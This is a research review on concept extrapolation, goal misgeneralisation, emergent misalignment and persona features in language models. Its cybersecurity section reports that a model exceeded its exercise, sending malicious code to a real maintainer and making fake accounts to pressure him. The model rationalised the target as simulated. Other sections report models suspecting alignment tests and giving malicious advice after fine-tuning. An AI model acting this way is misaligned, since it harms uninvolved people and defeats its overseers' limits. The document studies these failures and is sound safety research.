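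Armstrong thinks that including the right interpretation among the candidates is harder than choosing it. If an AI is unsure whether people want more happy humans or more videos of happy humans, he considers most of the problem solved.

### One coin and two goals

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested this on a simple platform game. The player starts at the left of each level and must reach a coin while avoiding lava and monsters. In training, the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place.

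Their own agent, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), started with the same kind of training. It then explored 50 levels with displaced coins, where it received no reward. It mostly moved right and saved the images from its first 50 time steps. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin.

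The researchers tried two ways of using the two candidate rewards. In the first, a "prudent" agent maximised their average. In the second, the full version, a person looked at two images, each showing a situation that scored highly under one of the rewards, and picked the one that showed success. ACE then trained for 100,000 more steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

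| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves and jumps to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% |

An agent that has no information about the coin gets it more than half the time, just by running into it. The standard agent's 59% therefore isn't evidence that it was seeking the coin, and its small advantage over the uninformed agent probably comes from avoiding hazards. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin behind it, while ACE turned back and collected the coin.

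The result shows that one human answer can redirect an agent when the right interpretation is available. The 71.70% figure is harder to judge because Armstrong and colleagues do not report results for an agent trained with the correct reward on randomly placed coins. The remaining failures could therefore come from difficult levels or from a poor estimate of the reward. They also tested only one change in one game.

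Outsiders can't examine the most important step, forming the two candidates, because the algorithm is proprietary. *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough* (Kahn, 2023) reported that a patent was pending and that Armstrong had seen good progress with half as many new levels. The company wanted an agent to find the right goal the first time it met an unfamiliar case. This would matter outside games because a self-driving car can't safely practise on 50 pedestrians who cross in unexpected places.

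### Training two classifiers to disagree

A published method shows one way to form the candidates. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use the example of cows on grass and camels on sand. Their method, DivDis, trains a network with two outputs, or "heads", that share most of their calculations. Both heads learn to label the training photographs correctly. On a separate set of unlabelled photographs from the new setting, training also makes their predictions as independent of each other as possible, by minimising the mutual information

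I = Σ p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) log₂ [p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) / (p(ŷ₁) × p(ŷ₂))]

where ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the two heads' answers and the sum runs over all combinations of answers. Suppose the new photographs contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand:

| What the first head uses | What the second head uses | Photographs on which they agree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Background | 100% | 1 bit |
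| Background | Background, with the answers reversed | 0% | 1 bit |
| Background | Animal | 50% | 0 bits |

Rewarding disagreement alone would favour the middle row, where both heads still depend on the background, whereas rewarding independence favours the last row. The system then requests labels for the photographs on which the heads differ most and keeps the head that gets more of them right. A person can instead compare the two heads' attribution maps and choose the head that relies on the animal.

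In one test, every waterbird in the training pictures was on water and every landbird on land. DivDis used 16 labelled pictures from the new setting to choose between its heads, and reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group. Two independently trained networks reached only 36.0% with the same selection step, because both had learned to rely on the background. DivDis also did better with four labels than two other methods did with 128.

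The results on celebrity hair colour were weaker. On the standard version of that dataset, DivDis reached 55.0% accuracy on the worst group. An earlier method reached 81.1% when developers could tune it using group labels, and 40.6% when they could use only average accuracy. But on a more realistic problem, detecting tumours in images from a new hospital, DivDis scored 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images.

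ACE and DivDis both use new unlabelled data to separate the possible meanings of a concept, and very little human input to choose one. But ACE also has to learn how to pursue the goal it has inferred, while DivDis only has to label pictures.

### What later tests found

The choice of unlabelled data matters more than the first results suggested. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared DivDis with D-BAT, a method that rewards disagreement on every unlabelled picture, while varying how often the shortcut gave the right answer on those pictures. DivDis worked best when the shortcut was right half the time, and D-BAT worked best when it was always wrong. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the data departed from these conditions.

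For example, if 95% of the unlabelled cow and camel photographs still have the usual background, the animal rule and the background rule share about 0.71 bits of information. DivDis would penalise that pair heavily, even though it is the pair a person would want. Developers can't measure how often the background rule is right without labels for the new photographs, so they can't be sure which method to use.

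Benoit and colleagues also found that the second-best choice of network design and pretraining could lower the score by up to 20 points, and that forming more than two readings gave no meaningful improvement. All these results assume that somebody always picks the best reading, so the lost points come from failing to form that reading. This supports Armstrong's view that finding good candidate readings is the harder part.

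*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons to keep several readings. Its experiments use models that adjust themselves to new unlabelled pictures by making their own predictions more confident. Five runs on badly blurred photographs, differing only in their random numbers, ended up almost equally confident, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The most confident run scored only 34.6%, so confidence did not show which reading was best. Keeping several adjusted copies of a model, making them differ from one another and combining their predictions improved accuracy by 1 to 4 points in various tests. DivDis improved accuracy much more on the birds, but this method needs no labels for the new pictures.

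Other researchers use disagreement between a model's heads as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) treats inputs on which differently biased heads disagree as outliers. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains heads to label clear images correctly and to disagree on blurred ones. However, the heads may disagree on a case that people find obvious.

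*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that training an agent on the situations where it falls furthest short of the best possible result helps prevent goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, these would include levels where running right misses the coin. This approach requires the correct reward in those situations, which ACE did not have.

### Knowing when to ask

An agent that can ask for help might not need to form several readings. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on the original CoinRun levels. On new levels where the coin had been moved, they let it request its next move from an expert, which was another agent trained on those levels. They tried five rules for when to ask, all based on how unsure the agent was about its next action.

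Asking for help improved the results, but the agent asked at the wrong time. It usually ran past the coin and asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already made the mistake. Asking at random moments worked significantly better. Detecting unusual images to decide when to ask worked about as well as asking at random, but the requests were still unrelated to the coin's position.

To see what well-timed requests for help would look like, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the new levels. The one that received the game's images asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one that received only the agent's internal representation asked more often when the coin was absent. The researchers conclude that the agent had no representation of the coin. It didn't need one in training, where going right was enough.

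Deferring to people has a serious limit, because an agent can only recognise that "get the coin" and "go to the right" require different actions if it represents both goals. ACE avoided the problem by analysing saved images of the new levels. Teaching an agent the concept "coin" in advance might also help, even if the concept makes no difference to its reward in training.

### Do factual concepts depend on values?

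Factual concepts can need this kind of care too, not only moral ones. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by the Alignment Research Center, considers an AI that predicts what cameras will show. The AI may have information that somebody will tamper with a camera, even though the pictures will look normal. The report discusses how to train the AI to disclose such facts, so that people could judge its plans by their own values without having to teach it those values.

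Robert Miles, an AI safety educator, argues in *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* that learning concepts from examples limited to factual questions won't work in very unfamiliar situations. When people meet something their concepts don't fit, they revise the concepts, and how they do so depends on what they care about. Factual examples contain no information about that, so a system could learn people's current concepts perfectly and still not know how people would extend them.

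A longer write-up, *implications of automated ontology identification*, illustrates this with a paragliding event whose organisers distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. A very experienced pilot then arrived from abroad without a local licence. The facts were clear, but the organisers still had to decide how to classify the visitor based on their goals. They might treat the visitor as licensed if they cared most about safety, for instance, but might not if they cared most about legal liability.

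The write-up describes a surgical plan that would turn a dog into its own mirror image. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve, because its molecules would have the wrong handedness to digest any food on Earth. A system asked only "Is the dog healthy?" should not simply answer yes. But if a diamond became its own mirror image, its owner would still have the diamond. Rotating either one would do no harm. The write-up argues that a system would need to know what people value in dogs and diamonds to tell which changes matter.

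The write-up also gives a more formal argument. Suppose a training method always produces a system that never answers yes wrongly and correctly answers yes in at least one case beyond its examples. Developers could keep adding such cases to the examples and retraining. If every round succeeds, the system eventually answers every case, including those where people would have to revise the concept. Otherwise it must recognise where to stop, and the write-up argues that this also requires knowing people's values. It acknowledges that the argument is not a formal proof of impossibility.

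Several readers replied that a system could leave unclear cases unanswered. If a plan would take a diamond apart and rebuild it, the system could call the result ambiguous, and a planner could look for a plan that leaves the diamond plainly intact. Another reader pointed out that many cases are conceptually clear but too complicated for people to check, and that the process could stop once it had covered those. Still another objected that the formal argument assumes success in every round, including rounds with ambiguous cases, where there was already good reason to doubt it.

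These replies weaken the argument considerably. A system doesn't need to find the exact point at which people would revise a concept, because it can stop before reaching it. If it refuses to approve mirror-imaging either a dog or a diamond, it will be right about the dog, and its mistake about the diamond will do little harm.

But a system can't defer whenever something is new, because every situation is new in some way. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong, gives the example of the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that keeps getting longer. Every day it is longer than in any training example, but people's values don't change as a result. Armstrong replies that a system should assume values don't reverse for no reason, and that people would say so if asked. That assumption is itself information about human values, so Miles is right that a system needs some. But it may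 need only a rough idea of which changes matter, and language models can get much of that from text in which people discuss what they care about.

The view that a set of concepts is good only relative to someone's values is older than this debate, and *What's a good ontology?* (2015) states it directly. Similarity judgements that change with context, as with the dog, the canoe and the horse-drawn cart, are a mild everyday example.

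### When people can answer

If people already know the answer, a few questions can be enough to identify the right rule. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that, when a finite list of rules includes the right one, one label for each pair of rules, from a region where the two disagree, is enough to identify it. A system that can choose its questions one at a time needs at most M − 1 questions for M rules, because each answer about a case on which two remaining rules disagree eliminates at least one of them. CoinRun has two rules, so one question is enough.

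Choosing these questions well saves effort. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) describes a way to choose between existing models by labelling a few selected items from the new data. It notes that models with higher accuracy on old data are sometimes no more accurate on new data, or even less accurate, so the old labels aren't a reliable basis for choosing.

People may also give a confident answer because they don't know an important fact. Someone who had never heard of molecular handedness would probably approve the surgery on the dog. The system would have to explain that the dog couldn't eat afterwards. The person could then answer easily, because their values were already settled and they lacked only that fact.

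Sometimes people have no settled answer even when they know all the facts. Armstrong observes that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because it is usually clear who is human, and that some of the fiercest disputes concern unclear cases such as embryos. The concept of human rights would be harder to apply if many Neanderthals were still alive. He also thinks that people's intuitions about fairness depend so much on how a story is told that a storyteller can make almost any behaviour seem fair. If a system asked one question in only one wording, the answer might mostly reflect that wording.

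A sensible check would be to ask different people the question in different words, after explaining the consequences. If the answers agree, the system can treat them as a label. If they don't, more questions of the same kind won't help, and picking the majority answer would hide the disagreement. Armstrong calls asking people a "stopgap" for current systems, partly because he expects future AI to face questions that people can't answer reliably.

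The alternative is to look for an action that does reasonably well under every reading. Armstrong suggests adding up the logarithms of the scores, so that a reading gains less and less from each further improvement. With invented figures, the choice between happy people and videos of happy people might look like this:

| Plan | Score if people matter | Score if videos matter | Average | Sum of logarithms (base 10) |
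|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on people | 100 | 1 | 50.5 | 2.0 |
| Everything on videos | 1 | 100 | 50.5 | 2.0 |
| Half on each | 50 | 50 | 50 | 3.4 |

The two extreme plans score slightly higher than the compromise on the average, but the compromise scores clearly higher on the logarithms, as it would under the worst-case rule in Inverse Reward Design. The prudent ACE agent could use a plain average because it can often collect a coin and go right in the same level.

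Armstrong accepts that compromise fails when what is good under one reading is exactly what is bad under the other. People may then be able to avoid creating the disputed case, an option he suggests for beings whose rights would be unclear. If the case already exists, people have to decide it themselves. A system that waits for their decision may still favour one side, because waiting leaves things as they are.

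## Does a model that has a concept act on it?

Even when people agree on what a concept means in a new case, a model that has the concept may not use it. There are three things to separate:

- A model represents a concept if its internal numbers contain it, so that a simple classifier can read it from them.
- It judges with the concept if it answers questions about it correctly.
- It acts on the concept if changing the relevant fact, and nothing else, changes what it does.

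A model can have a concept without using it, or use it in judgements without acting on it. The ordinary network that Mummadi and colleagues studied already had most of the features it needed to recognise blurred pictures, but gave them little weight. Delphi only judged actions that people described to it, so its accuracy doesn't show how an agent would behave. General-purpose language models both answer questions and carry out tasks, so researchers can compare a model's answers about a situation with its actions in that situation.

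### A cybersecurity test replayed

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

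The model had described the maintainer as a simulated "persona". If it was simply mistaken, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the episode.

On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They let the model continue its task from each edited summary, while another program invented the responses so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the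 limits of the exercise.

The clarifications changed the model's answers but not its conduct. Given about four of them, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. (Preparing an attack counted as continuing it.) Adding a section that told the model not to attack reduced this to 3 runs out of 25, which suggests that the model could stop but did not conclude from the facts that it should.

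Other models showed the same gap, though its size depended on what they were asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. When they were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it also showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test.

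One likely reason for the gap is that a direct question brings up harm, whereas the task does not. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When models did reason about harm, they often concluded that the target was simulated, sometimes on very weak evidence. Mythos 5, for example, treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was not human, although many human developers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues found that all the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and that Mythos 5 reached this conclusion more often as the task went on.

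The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training to complete tasks encourages it, but they didn't have the information about training they needed to check. A reminder might be enough for a model that never considers harm, but a model that argues the harm away could also argue away the reminder.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks are. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in its reasoning when it did not:

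| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
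| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect score, but GPT-5.5 might have attacked if doing so had been easier. The low scores of the newer Claude models are also hard to interpret, because these models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. GPT-6 Astra's score may not predict its behaviour on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs it described its tool results as fabricated. All the evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, and a model may act on its judgement more reliably in other work.

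### How one bad habit spreads

In the replay, a model could apply a concept when asked, but the concept had little influence on what it did. Conversely, a concept that nobody meant to teach can influence behaviour far beyond the training examples.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in unrelated areas. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of malicious answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

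When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code alone had not caused it. The insecure examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "behave like someone who would secretly do this". An honest request for teaching material explains the code without implying a malicious author.

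Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded wrong answers. The researchers suspect that training drew on something already in the model, because a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example.

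To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's representation into many features that people can often interpret. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training. They then tested these by steering, adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's internal numbers while it writes. The most powerful feature responded strongly to speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

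Their explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character in pretraining. Training on insecure code or bad advice strengthens a villainous one, because that lowers the training error, and the villain's other habits become stronger too. The villain is a human concept that carries over very well to new situations. Li and colleagues relied on similar generalisation when their model extended a value from cheese to art and transport.

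A model's representations can also change before its measured behaviour does. When 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, but the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misbehaviour appeared in the test once the share of bad examples reached somewhere between 25% and 75%.

### Is it really a character?

Later work on other models partly supports the explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice. Steering an otherwise well-behaved model with one feature, for a harmful persona, raised the rate to 62%.

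Steering can damage a model in many ways, so Vetter and colleagues also tried features chosen at random from those that had changed most. In the three models they report, the highest rate of coherent misalignment averaged 0.2% or less with random features and 2.2% to 4.6% with features that people had selected from their descriptions. Human interpretation helped to find features that cause misalignment, although only a fifth of the selected features caused any.

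They then searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful features and found stories about villains and domination. Training on those pages did not reliably make a model misaligned, but training on model-written questions and answers based on the same content did. The form of the examples matters, perhaps because the questions and answers show the assistant itself behaving badly.

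Nadaf looked for the character before any bad training. He had Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, process the same responses after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the words were the same, the difference between the model's two representations reflects who is speaking. Nadaf summarised this difference with four directions in each of four subjects, such as code and sports. The directions for different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, so the model already had something like a general notion of a reckless speaker.

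This favours the view that a model treats bad examples as evidence about their author. On the rival view, misalignment spreads because training for one task happens to disturb parts of the model that other tasks use. Nadaf also found that spreading the same amount of bad data over four subjects produced more broad misalignment than he could explain by combining separately trained changes or by the variety of the data. That fits the first view, because bad advice in four fields is stronger evidence about an author's character than bad advice in one.

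However, his model's answers did not reproduce the original contrast between insecure and educational code. Insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and educational code 4.5% to 8.0%. The difference in the expected direction appeared only in the first step of training, before the model had changed.

Several other findings complicate the picture:

- *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five most important attention units were the same in models trained on different kinds of bad data, which suggests a common mechanism.
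- *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that the training method matters. Low-rank fine-tuning, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added numbers, moved a 32-billion-parameter model towards the persona when the code was insecure. Full fine-tuning moved it away from the persona whatever the data.
- Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to surface features of the data. Wang and colleagues had restored a misaligned model with only 120 examples of good code. In the experiments by Rao and colleagues, most such rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for the length of the responses.
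- *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that a model may partly be forgetting its earlier safety training.

The term may also cover several different changes. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. A learned character explains some of these results well, and both interventions and correlations support that explanation, but it probably doesn't explain all of them.

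### Blocking a concept during training

If a concept spreads bad behaviour, developers can try to stop training from using it. In concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, people inspect directions in a model's representation, decide which ones stand for unwanted concepts, and block those while the model trains. For a direction v of length 1, the block changes the representation h to

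h′ = h − (h · v)v

The product h · v measures how strongly the concept is present, and the formula subtracts that much of v from h. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Strengthening the concept then can't reduce the training error, so the model has to fit the examples in some other way. By contrast, a finished image classifier may already depend on a concept by the time it is deleted.

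*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the method made emergent misalignment about ten times rarer in the two models Casademunt and colleagues tried it on. To use it, a developer needs access to the model's internal numbers, a sparse autoencoder trained for that model, and people to interpret the features. When Vetter and colleagues tested the features that people had picked out, most had no such effect, so interpretation alone is not a safe way to choose what to block.

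Nadaf's version of the method removed the persona directions throughout training on bad data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions made no difference. But the model also stopped showing the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. This makes the result less useful, because a developer who blocks a concept usually wants the model to learn everything else in the data. Nadaf also tested only one model.

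Timing also mattered. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the persona out of a model's weights after the bad training, and none removed the misaligned tendency.

### Giving the same examples another reason

Inoculation prompting, proposed in 2025 by Tan and colleagues and by Wichers and colleagues, changes the apparent reason for the bad behaviour instead of the model's representation. The developer adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "write insecure code", and leaves it out when the model is in use. The security-course control by Betley and colleagues worked similarly.

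Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explain why this should work. In a common form of training on preferred responses, the best possible result is a model π\* with

log π\*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (1/β) Σ log cᵢ(x, y) + constant

Here π₀ is the model before training, x is the request and y is the response. Each cᵢ measures how strongly the response shows one of the concepts that training rewards, and β sets how close the model must stay to π₀. The sum is what the model has to learn. If an instruction already makes an unwanted concept likely, the first term accounts for that concept instead of the sum, and training is less likely to build it into the model.

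In a simplified case, a model chooses between secure and insecure code, and each insecure training example pushes it towards insecure code in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability it already gives to insecure code. If p is 2% without the instruction and 90% with it, the instruction reduces the push from 0.98 to 0.10. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues removed their instruction about ethics before training, so that Claude had to learn to give the good responses without being asked.

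Bhalla and colleagues tested inoculation on Llama 3.1 8B by planting five traits, including formality, overconfidence and avoiding conflict, in 5% of the prompts in its training data. Inoculation substantially reduced how often the model showed the traits afterwards, as did steering the model towards the trait during training and subtracting the trait from the reward. The reduction varied by trait. The traits were mostly matters of conversational style, so the test provides little evidence about harmful actions by agents.

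Inoculation needs no access to the model's internal numbers, but someone has to know which trait to name. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also warns that it leaves the bad behaviour latent. The model has learned to misbehave when instructed to, and a similar request in use might bring the behaviour back. The paper recommends stopping the fine-tuning early and reports tests of this on models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters.

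### What would show a change in conduct

Both interventions affect which of a model's existing concepts training connects to its behaviour, without giving it new ones. A test of concept teaching should measure that connection directly.

Researchers could write pairs of tasks that differ in one fact. In one version of a cybersecurity exercise, for example, the target would be a simulated account that the rules allow the model to attack. In the other, it would be a stranger's real account. The reward for finishing and the difficulty of the attack would be the same. Three models might produce these invented results:

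| Model | Says that attacking the stranger is harmful | Attacks the permitted target | Attacks the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| C | 95% | 90% | 5% |

All three give the same answers, but only model C acts on the difference. Model B is safer than model A, but it may have learned only to avoid anything that looks like an attack. A test that reported only attacks on strangers would give B and C the same score.

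If teaching a concept improves conduct, the gap between the last two columns should grow after the lessons. It should grow more than in a copy of the model trained on the same number of examples of good conduct without the concept, or in one that only practised answering questions about harm. The tasks should include kinds of harm not covered in the lessons and run long enough for the model's later reasoning to overturn its first judgement. Both versions of each task should look equally like a test, so that suspicion of being tested can't explain the difference.

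Researchers could also block the model's representation of harm. If that representation stops the model from attacking the stranger, blocking it should make such attacks more common, while blocking random directions should not.
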